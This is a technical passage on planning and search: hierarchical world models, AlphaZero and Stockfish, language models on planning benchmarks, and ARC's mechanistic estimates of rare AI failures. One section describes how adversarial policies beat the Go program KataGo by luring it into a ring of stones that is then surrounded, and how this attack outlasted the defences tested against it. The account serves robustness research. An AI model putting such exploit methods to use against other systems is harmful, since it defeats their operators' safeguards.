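*Temporal abstraction* reduces both the number of predictions in a plan and the number of plans. The planner chooses among *macro-actions*, which each stand for a whole sequence of elementary actions. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave the standard definition of a flexible kind of macro-action, the *option*, in 1999. An option has three parts:

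- a set of states in which it can start;
- a policy to follow while it runs;
- a probability of stopping in each state.

For example, "go to the door" can start anywhere in the room, steers towards the door and around anyone in the way, and stops at the door. A planner can compare options with almost the same equation that it uses for single actions:

V(s) = max over options o of { R(s, o) + Σ P(s′ | s, o) · V(s′) }

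R is the expected discounted reward while the option runs. P combines the probability of stopping in state s′ with the discount for the time taken. With γ = 0.9, for example, a 20-step option multiplies the later value by 0.12.

Suppose a robot has 10 possible actions and has to plan 12 steps, which gives 10¹² possible plans. If it first plans with 10 macro-actions that each cover three steps, a plan has four stages, so there are 10⁴ = 10,000 coarse plans. The robot chooses the best one, then searches 10³ = 1,000 detailed sequences for each of its four stages. The total is 14,000 evaluations, about 70 million times fewer than the 10¹² needed to check every plan.

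The calculation assumes that the robot can solve each stage separately, so that how it carries out one stage affects the others only through the state that the coarse plan specifies for the end of that stage. Suppose the first stage is to pick up a cup and the second is to place it upright on a low shelf. If the coarse plan specifies only "holding the cup", the robot may choose a grip that makes the second stage impossible. The calculation also assumes that the ten macro-actions include the stages of a good plan and that each stage can be achieved in three steps.

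Making fewer predictions doesn't guarantee a smaller error. By the simulation lemma, four long predictions have a lower error bound than 12 short ones only if each long prediction's error is less than three times that of a short one.

### Planning on two levels

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta, New York University, Mila and Brown University, applies this idea to robots that plan from camera images. Its method, HWM, uses two world models with the same kind of latent state. The low-level model predicts the effect of ordinary movements. To train the high-level model for the robot arm, the researchers took recordings of up to four seconds and picked three moments from each. A network compressed all the movements between two of these moments into a macro-action of four numbers. The high-level model learned to predict the latent state at the later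 moment from the latent state at the earlier moment and the macro-action.

The robot receives a picture of the goal and plans as follows:

1. Search for the sequence of macro-actions whose predicted final state is closest to the goal.
2. Take the first state predicted in that sequence as a subgoal.
3. Search for movements whose predicted result is closest to the subgoal.
4. Carry out the first movements, observe, and repeat from step 1.

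Both searches use the *cross-entropy method*, which tries random candidates, keeps the best ones, and draws new candidates near them.

The researchers tested HWM on a real robot arm and compared it with a *flat* planner, which uses V-JEPA 2's world model to search directly over movements.

| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 60% |
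| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

The flat planner fails at picking and placing because the robot first has to move away from the final position, which increases the planner's measured distance from the goal picture. In earlier tests, V-JEPA 2 could do this kind of task only because people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, whereas HWM predicts those stages itself.

It also compared well with π₀.₅-DROID, a model that turns images and a language instruction directly into movements. π₀.₅-DROID succeeded on 68% of the cup tasks and 36% of the box tasks, after training on about 77 times as much data. The comparison isn't exact, because π₀.₅-DROID worked from instructions in words.

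The percentages for each object come from 50 attempts, five at each of ten set-ups. Attempts at the same set-up usually had similar outcomes, so the 50 attempts provide less evidence than 50 independent ones would, but the gap between 0% and 70% is still too large to be due to chance. Most of HWM's failures were near misses or errors in judging depth, which suggests that the subgoals lacked some of the detail needed for precise movements.

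The researchers also used Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. Distance here is the number of steps between the start and the goal in a recording.

| Distance | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| 75 steps | 17% | 61% |

HWM's advantage over the flat planner grows with distance to the goal, which is consistent with hierarchy reducing the effects of a long horizon. Enlarging the flat planner's network did not close the gap. On mazes with unfamiliar layouts, HWM reached the most distant goals 83% of the time, compared with 44% for the flat planner. Replacing HWM's compressed macro-actions with plain lists of movements lowered its success rate to 37%, so compressing the search mattered as well as shortening the rollout.

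A separate test measured compounding error directly. To predict two seconds ahead, the low-level model needed up to 16 steps and the high-level model needed one. The low-level model was more accurate up to about one second and the high-level model beyond about a second and a half, which supports using both.

### When search exploits the model's errors

Adding a second level can also make planning worse. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried the same design on LeWorldModel, a much smaller world model. They left the original model unchanged and added a high-level model and planner. These are the success rates on Push-T:

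| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Two levels | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Two levels, search restricted | — | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Two levels, search restricted, subgoals fixed at the start | — | 64.0% | 22.0% |

The plain two-level planner did worse than the flat one at every distance. To find out why, the researchers replaced its subgoals with real intermediate states from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%, so the low-level planner could follow good subgoals, and the main problem was that the high-level planner produced bad ones.

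They then compared the high-level model's predictions for two kinds of macro-action. For macro-actions taken from recordings, the error was 0.081 at the first subgoal and 0.216 at the second. For those chosen by the search, it was 0.347 at the first and only 0.011 at the second. The search had found macro-actions that seemed to reach the goal more precisely than the recorded ones, but through an intermediate state that made little sense. The model had been trained only on macro-actions from real movements, while the search could choose any values the format allowed. These included values that no real movement would produce, for which the model's predictions were unreliable.

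Choosing actions by predicted outcome tends to favor actions whose predicted values are too high. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth nothing, and the errors in their predicted values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 3.2. Considering more plans makes the problem worse, because the planner has more chances to find one whose predicted value is too high. A model can therefore have a small average error but a large error on the selected plan.

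Restricting the search to macro-actions close to recorded ones partly solved the problem, raising success at 75 steps to 32.7%, well above the flat planner. At 50 steps, the restricted planner beat the flat one only when it also kept its original subgoals and replanned just the movements. At 75 steps, keeping the original subgoals lowered success, presumably because the later ones were less accurate. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, since Caselli and colleagues report each planner's best result from a range of settings. They also caution that HWM did better on Push-T with a larger model, so their result applies to small, frozen models and not to hierarchy in general.

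*WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in another hierarchical planner. On Push-T, intensive search achieved a much better predicted outcome than a network that proposed plans resembling human demonstrations (an objective value of 16.9, compared with 73.7, where lower is better). But the search succeeded in only 42% of attempts, and the network in 48%. Replacing the search with such networks, a form of amortised inference, also made whole attempts 10 to 19 times faster on long tasks, because search had taken about 97% of the running time.

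*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a high-level model that predicts the next subgoal without taking macro-actions as input, so a search has no artificial macro-actions to exploit. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a single model that both proposes likely actions and predicts their results. Success on long tasks rose from 10.9% with earlier models of this type to 46.2%, so more than half of attempts still fail.

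### Levels that leave out different details

HWM's two levels represent the world in the same way, so the high-level model has to predict details that hardly matter over long periods. In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), from LeCun's company and its academic partners, each level has its own latent state and predicts twice as far ahead as the level below. All the levels are trained together.

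They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which has to find its way through a maze using camera images.

| Levels | Success |
|---|---|
| 1 (flat planner) | 18.0% |
| 2 | 39.3% |
| 3 | 73.3% |
| 4 | 63.3% |

The three-level planner also needed less computation than the flat one. The higher levels kept the ant's position but lost most of the information about its legs, which move back and forth much faster than the ant crosses the maze. The network was trained to produce states that are easy to predict, and a leg's position is hard to predict over a long step. Using longer steps (temporal abstraction) therefore led to less detailed states (state abstraction), even though the network wasn't explicitly trained to ignore the legs.

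Leaving out the legs also gives the planner a better measure of progress. At the lowest level, nearly all distant places in the maze appeared equally far from the goal, while at higher levels the distance fell steadily along the corridors. To test this benefit without subgoals, Zhang and colleagues planned with the lowest level alone but measured the distance to the goal at a higher one. In the three-level model, this gave a success rate of only 22%, so subgoals account for most of the gain. Yet a version with subgoals and a single shared latent state had little more than half of H-JEPA's success rate, so combining the two works much better than using either alone.

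These results don't extend to every task. On Push-T, fast and slow details are harder to separate, and the higher levels discarded little. Three levels did worse than two there, probably because the recordings are short and only 58% of the usual training data was long enough to use. With recordings of real robots, Zhang and colleagues checked only how closely the plans matched an expert's movements. No robot carried out the plans.

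### Predicting where a policy leads

A planner can also use complete policies as its macro-actions. For this it needs to know which states each policy will visit over a long period. The *successor measure* gives this information:

m(X | s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · P(the state after k + 1 steps is in X), summing over k = 0, 1, 2, …

If a process starts from state s and action a, follows the policy from then on, and stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, then m(X | s, a) is the probability that it stops in one of the states in X. The process stops after 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead.

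In the workshop with γ = 0.9, suppose the owner runs a good machine and then follows the best policy. The successor measure is 90.8% for a good machine and 9.2% for a worn one. A good machine earns 10 per step and a worn one costs 5 to service, so the expected reward at the stopping time is 0.908 × 10 − 0.092 × 5 = 8.62. Multiplying by the average stopping time of 10 gives 86.2 without a rollout, which matches the average value of the next state from the full calculation in the previous section.

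In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) train a network to draw random states from this distribution. They call it "jumpy" because each prediction skips many steps. Training doesn't require long recordings. With probability 1 − γ, the correct answer is the next recorded state. Otherwise, it is a state drawn from the successor measure at that next state, and the network itself can supply this sample.

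The network therefore trains on its own predictions as targets, so errors in them can still feed back during training. To limit this, the researchers train one network for many values of γ and require its long-range predictions to agree with combinations of its shorter-range ones.

To evaluate a plan that uses three policies in turn, the planner draws a state that the first policy might lead to, then one that the second might reach from there, then one that the third might reach from the second's state. It estimates the plan's value as a weighted sum of the rewards in these three states, which is correct on average if the network is accurate. Each estimate takes three predictions, even if the plan covers 300 steps. On long tasks, this method performed about three times as well on average as planning with single actions.

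A planner can use the successor measure to estimate how much time a robot will spend near its charger, but not whether the robot will get there before its battery runs out, because the measure does not give the order of events. The agent must also start with a set of useful policies.

In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) tested how far such jumps can extend a plan. Their simulated robot rearranges blocks with skills such as stacking one block on another. Each skill takes 256 control steps, but the world model predicts its result in one step, so a task with 14 skills needs 14 predictions instead of 3,584.

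With hand-written descriptions of the skills, the robot succeeded in over 90% of tasks that needed up to six skills. The best method that learned its own descriptions succeeded half to three quarters as often on tasks that needed two to five skills. Much of the hand-written version's advantage came from rules about when each skill was possible, such as not moving a block that has another on top. These rules serve the same purpose as the set of starting states in an option.

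Success declined beyond six skills. The researchers attribute the decline to the search for a good sequence rather than to the world model. If ten skills are possible at every stage, a task with 14 stages still allows 10¹⁴ sequences.

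## Search guided by learned evaluations

Programs that play board games can predict the result of every move perfectly, but there are far too many sequences of moves to try them all. The best of these programs learn a value function, which lets the search stop before the end of each game. They also learn a *policy network* to estimate which moves are likely to be good, so the search can skip most of the others.

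If each position allows 30 moves, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences of ten moves. Stopping after four moves reduces the number to 810,000. Looking ten moves ahead but considering only three options at each step reduces it to 59,049, and considering three options for only four moves reduces it to 81.

The workshop from the first section shows why stopping early can be safe. Without a value function, the owner of a worn machine had to look four steps ahead to see that servicing beats running. If she knows the values of the states one step ahead (87.6 for a good machine, 73.9 for a worn one and 48.9 for a broken one), she only needs to look that far. Running is worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 73.9 + 0.5 × 48.9), or about 65, and servicing is worth −5 + 0.9 × 87.6, or about 74. She would still make the right choice with rough values, as long as none of the three is off by more than 4.7.

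Skipping moves is riskier, because the policy network may assign a low probability to the best move. Traditional chess programs use *alpha-beta search*, which skips only moves that cannot affect the result. For example, once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. If it happens to try the best moves first, a ten-step search takes about 49 million evaluations and gives the same answer as a full search, which takes 6 × 10¹⁴.

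### One round of tree search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, uses a single network as both its policy and its value function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The program uses these outputs in *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Older versions of the method evaluated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game, but AlphaZero uses the network's value instead.

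For every move a from a position s, the tree stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions that the search has evaluated through that move. *AlphaViT* (2024) sets out the steps of one round, or *simulation*:

1. **Select.** Start at the current position and keep following the move with the highest score, until the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The score is Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)), where N(s) is the number of visits to the position and c is a constant.
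2. **Expand and evaluate.** Add the new position to the tree and run the network on it. If the game is over, use the actual result.
3. **Back up.** Update the visit counts and averages of all the moves on the way there, reversing the sign of the value for the opponent's moves.

The first term of the score favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

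Suppose the program has run 16 simulations. The first evaluated the current position, and the other 15 tried three possible moves. With c = 1, the scores are:

| Move | P | N | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 + 0.1 × 4/2 = −0.10 |

The next simulation follows B, where the opponent has two replies. X has a probability of 0.7, two visits and an average of −0.10 for the opponent. Y has a probability of 0.3 and no visits, so its average counts as 0. The scores are 0.30 for X and 0.52 for Y, so the search tries Y. The network evaluates the resulting position at −0.60 for the program's side, which lowers B's average from 0.20 to 0. B's score is now 0.25 and A's is 0.31, so the next simulation goes to A. Whenever the search returns to B, it will try Y first, and B's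 average will probably fall further.

The program plays the move with the most visits after a fixed number of simulations or when its time runs out. Alpha-beta search instead assumes that each side picks the move with the best evaluation. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging evaluations suits a neural network better, because the network's errors tend to cancel out over many positions, while picking the best evaluation can carry the largest error up to the current position.

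AlphaZero learns by playing against itself with 800 simulations per move. Training adjusts the network's value estimates towards the final result of each game and its move probabilities towards the share of search visits each move received. The network learns to give the answer the search would have reached, a form of amortised inference, so the next search starts from better estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this loop to *policy iteration*, a classical method that calculates the exact value of a policy and then picks the best action in every state according to those values. Each round of policy iteration is certain to improve the policy unless it is already optimal, but AlphaZero has no such guarantee because its values are estimates.

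### How much looking ahead is worth

Suppose a value estimate is off by at most ε in every state. A planner with a perfect model searches every branch d steps ahead, applies the estimate there, takes the best first action, and then plans again. Compared with the optimal policy, it loses at most

2γᵈε / (1 − γ)

For d = 1, this is a standard result that *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates. As with merged states, a single choice can fall short of the best action by twice the error in the actions' values, here 2γε. Such a mistake can happen at every step, which gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). Each further step of lookahead multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by γ, as *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) proves for two-player games. Looking d − 1 steps ahead therefore reduces ε to γᵈ⁻¹ε, and substituting this into the one-step result gives the formula.

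The table uses ε = 0.1 and rewards of at most 1.

| γ | Greatest possible value | Bound at d = 1 | Bound at d = 10 | Extra steps needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 69 |

Training that halves ε, the error in the value function, also halves the bound. At γ = 0.9, this lowers the bound about as much as searching seven steps deeper, which with 30 actions per step means examining 22 billion times as many sequences. At γ = 0.99, it lowers the bound about as much as searching 69 steps deeper, which no computer could do exhaustively. Planners therefore gain more from better evaluations, relative to deeper search, as the horizon gets longer.

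The formula gives no finite bound for chess, because a win counts the same however long it takes, which makes γ = 1. Search helps in chess mainly because some positions are easier to evaluate than others. In the middle of a queen exchange, a count of the pieces is misleading, but two moves later it is accurate. The chess program Stockfish therefore searches until no captures or checks are pending, and only then evaluates the position.

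The formula also assumes that the search makes no mistakes, but *TD-M(PC)²* gives a more general bound that allows for them. As the search gets deeper, the part of that bound due to errors in the value function shrinks towards zero, but the part due to mistakes in the search does not. If the planner learns its model, as MuZero does, the model's errors also build up as the search gets deeper.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

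In 2017, Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against Stockfish 8, which used alpha-beta search and an evaluation function based on human chess knowledge. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, about 875 times as many as AlphaZero's 80,000. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72. It also beat a leading program at shogi (Japanese chess), winning 90 games, losing 8 and drawing 2. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody had found a successful hand-written evaluation function for Go, so learning one was the only option.

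The number of positions searched understates how much computation AlphaZero used. Its network did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish did. It played on four specialised AI chips, and its training used more than 5,000. Critics also objected that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute per move. In a 1,000-game rematch published in 2018, under conditions closer to those of a tournament, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

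Since then, the two approaches have grown more alike, and both programs now combine search with learned evaluations. Stockfish adopted a small neural network in 2020 that evaluates positions quickly enough for alpha-beta search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, continues AlphaZero's approach. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their *Elo ratings* in April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, and a lead of 208 points means an expected score of about 77%, counting a draw as half a win. AlphaZero's win therefore didn't show that a slow, accurate evaluation is better than a fast, rough one.

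### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players place pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size, and a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9 gave him a fixed standard for comparison. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. He then varied the size of the search tree from 1 to 512 positions.

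On the 9 × 9 board, a program given ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. More training can't reduce the search any further once the tree has shrunk to a single position. Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how often the program will play. Suppose the original training takes as much compute as searching for 1,000 moves. Training ten times as long takes as much compute as searching for another 9,000, and saves 14/15 of the search on every later move, so it reduces total compute after about 9,600 moves, or roughly 240 games.

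Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation for the even trade-off between the two is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Hex on a small board is a simple game, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

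In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tried to replace search altogether. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from human chess games, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the evaluations. The largest version had 270 million parameters. To play, it evaluates each legal move once and picks the one it rates highest, without working out any replies.

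In fast games on the website Lichess, the transformer earned a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. The two ratings come from separate pools of opponents, so they aren't directly comparable. A tournament among programs shows the transformer's strength more clearly.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2299 | — |
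| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | — | 2711 |

The first column shows AlphaZero and Leela playing with their value networks alone, and the second shows them with 400 simulations per move. Search raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela's by 440. The transformer was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish it learned from, so its expected score against that version is about 9%.

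On chess puzzles, however, the transformer was almost as good as AlphaZero with search, solving 95.4% to AlphaZero's 95.6%. A small difference in accuracy per move can matter much more over a game, which takes dozens of good moves, than in a puzzle, which takes only a few. The transformer also received only the current position, so it couldn't detect when it was about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

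The transformer was trained on evaluations that Stockfish had produced by search, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, or about 24 years. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) removes tree search from training as well. Its networks learn from their own games by looking only one step ahead.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

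Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2008 that someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner can confidently predict who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's next move. Anyone who could always predict the grandmaster's moves could play as well as the grandmaster.

Elo ratings make this kind of knowledge precise. A 400-point lead means an expected score of 91%, whatever moves the players choose. Jones found that a Hex program with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time, so we can predict the expected score between two programs without watching them play each other. He notes that the same figure follows from a simple model in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins.

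A prediction of this kind needs evidence that one player is stronger, knowledge of what that player is trying to achieve, and some assurance that the game resembles those in which the player has shown that strength. The spectator doesn't need to predict the moves, because the stronger player will adapt them to whatever the opponent does. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of the moves wouldn't replace the player's skill. Suppose a spectator correctly gives each of the grandmaster's actual moves a 60% chance. A player who chose moves at random from the spectator's probabilities would match all 40 moves of a game about once in 750 million games, and any move that differed might be a blunder.

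Knowing who will win is enough to place a bet, but it doesn't help the beginner choose a move. It also doesn't help predict things that don't matter to the winner, such as which pieces will remain on the board at the end. So a person who hands a task to a much more capable planner may be confident that it will succeed without knowing what side effects it will cause. A prediction based on a player's record also fails if the past games were unlike the next one.

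### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, an open-source Go program, is much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings. In the most effective attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

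The adversaries are poor Go players, and human amateurs beat them easily. Elo ratings cannot describe this, because any player who beats strong opponents gets a high rating. A 97% score corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so based on these games alone, the adversary's rating would be far above that of every human, including the amateurs who beat it. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

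Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of such positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations of the same ring.

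*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared AlphaZero's value estimates with the true values in a game small enough for a computer to check every position. It found the largest errors in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. In some cases, the network confidently predicted a loss in a position that was actually a win.

A program's average strength depends mostly on common positions, so it is a poor measure of errors in rare ones. Suppose a program badly misjudges one position in a million, and a game passes through 200 positions. Ordinary opponents will reach a misjudged position about once in 5,000 games, which barely affects the program's rating. An opponent who knows how to reach one can do so every game. The ε in the lookahead bound is the largest error in any state, so the bound can be very weak even when the program's average error is tiny.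 Deeper search would fix this only if it reached the point where the stones are lost.

Whether average strength is a good guide therefore depends on how a program encounters new situations. It may be adequate for a delivery robot on familiar roads, where nobody is trying to make the robot fail. It is a poor guide for a system that trades against competitors or guards a computer network, because opponents gain by finding the system's mistakes. A planner can also run into such mistakes without an opponent, because its search favors plans that its value function overrates.

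### Language models on planning problems

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) tests two ways of using a language model in search. In external search, an ordinary program builds the search tree and the model evaluates the positions. In internal search, the model writes out possible moves and their consequences as text before it chooses. Recent reasoning models do something similar without a fixed format, proposing a step, checking it, and going back if it fails.

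*Classical planning* is a strict test of this ability. A formal description gives the starting state, the goal, and the conditions and effects of every action, so a program can check whether a plan works. For example, a truck may have to collect packages in several cities and deliver them to others. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with dedicated planners on 360 new problems of eight types, some of which required more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per problem, without tools, while the dedicated planners had 30 minutes and a single processor core.

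To test whether the models relied on familiar words, the researchers also replaced every name, including "drive" and "truck", with a random string of characters. Dedicated planners use only a problem's formal structure, so the change doesn't affect them.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
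| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |

The overall ranking depends on the choice of problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems overall than the planner Scorpion Maidu only because of two types with repetitive solutions, making sandwiches and collecting spanners. It solved 89 of those 90 problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. On the other six types, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. The planners typically took seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of AI chips.

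Gemini may have solved some of the disguised problems by recognising their type and recalling solutions from its training data, but recognition can't explain most of its success. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar type of problem despite the disguise, but it did so for only four of the eight types. The disguise reduced its total by seven problems on those four types and by seven on the other four.

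Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued in 2023 and 2024 that language models cannot plan. In his view, they produce text that resembles plans in their training data without working out whether the actions would succeed. His group's best evidence was that performance collapsed when the names were disguised. By that test, these results contradict his claim for the strongest models. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling".

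Kambhampati's practical advice, to have a language model suggest plans and a separate program verify them, has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems with ordinary names, and a person may miss one impossible action in a plan of several hundred steps. A dedicated planner may run out of time, but it is built to return only valid plans. Some planners also provably find the shortest plan, which no language model can guarantee by itself.

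Chess is still much harder for language models. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, no language model was known to have reached competition level through written reasoning by April 2026. One likely reason is that a chess move has to work against every possible reply, while a plan needs only one sequence of actions that works.

The language model can also write a program that does the planning. The model then runs only once for each type of problem, and the program can solve new cases with little compute. In *GenePlan* (2026), programs written and repeatedly improved by GPT-4o models scored 0.91 on average for plan quality, where 1 means matching the best known plan. The established planner Fast Downward scored 0.93 with 30 minutes per problem. Disguising the names severely reduced the models' ability to write working programs. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL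 Planning* (2025) found that generated policies were faster on simple problems, but generated value functions combined with ordinary search solved more complex ones.

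## Estimating outcomes by analysis instead of sampling

The methods so far simulate fewer cases or move the simulation into training, but analysis can sometimes remove the simulation altogether. Suppose a program draws a number z from the standard normal distribution and outputs max(0, z), so that negative numbers become zero. Running it 10,000 times estimates the average output with a standard error of about 0.006. Calculus gives the exact average, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

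The second answer is a *mechanistic estimate*, one derived from a system's structure instead of from samples of its behaviour. Most recent work on these estimates comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group. Its researchers want to know how often an AI system would do something catastrophic when this happens too rarely to show up in tests.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a single catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but roughly estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million runs per condition.

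The estimate can be badly wrong if the conditions are not independent. Suppose one input in a billion meets all three for a common reason, such as containing a particular phrase. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Testing each condition separately would hardly reveal the error, because the phrase accounts for only a thousandth of the cases in which each condition holds.

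### The presumption of independence

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed treating quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and then revising the estimate. They called this the *presumption of independence*.

A small circuit shows how the revision works. Its inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are fair coin flips, and it outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being all ones, so presuming independence gives a 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1. But the pairs are correlated because both contain x₂. Adding their covariance of 1/16 raises the estimate to 1/8, which is the correct probability.

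Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, compares this kind of reasoning with sampling on a problem about prime numbers. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator assumes that the unchecked scores are balanced and independent, so it expects them to add zero to the total and gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

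If the scores behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, and the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times more accurate than a sample of 1,000. Mathematicians have proved that the scores balance out in the long run, but not that they are independent. If 70% of the numbers had an even number of factors, a sample would show this immediately, but the mechanistic estimate would stay wrong until someone supplied the reason for the imbalance.

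ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule allows running a system on particular inputs, but the results apply only to those inputs.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can do at least as well as sampling for every kind of program. Its *matching sampling principle* concerns a program with parameters θ that takes a context c and a random input x. An estimator receives θ, c, a tolerance ε and an explanation of the program's structure, and has to estimate the average output over x. The principle claims that some estimator, with a suitable explanation for each θ, meets three conditions:

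- It takes time of at most the order of 1/ε² runs of the program.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output.
- It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions set the time limit and allowed error to those of sampling with 1/ε² runs. For ε = 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its typical error must be no more than 1% of the output's standard deviation.

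The estimator needs an explanation because presuming independence can leave errors that sampling would detect. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but presuming independence gives 50%. A sample of 10,000 inputs is enough to start showing the difference. ARC argues that a gap too large to be chance must have a cause, which the explanation can include. Perhaps several gates share an input, as in the small circuit above, or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. In the second case, the explanation only has to list those ten bits for the estimator to get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations.

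ARC's first version of the principle had no contexts, and it failed because the explanation could simply state the answer. The explanation could be the number 0.49, which is well within the length limit of about the size of θ, and the estimator could copy it. With a 100-bit context, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages to estimate. An explanation within the length limit can't list them all, so it has to describe something general about the program.

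A good explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so a stronger version of the principle requires an algorithm that finds the explanation in about the time it took to train the network. ARC expects that this algorithm would have to follow training as it happens. Most cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs, and the same could be true of a finished network.

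### Cumulant propagation

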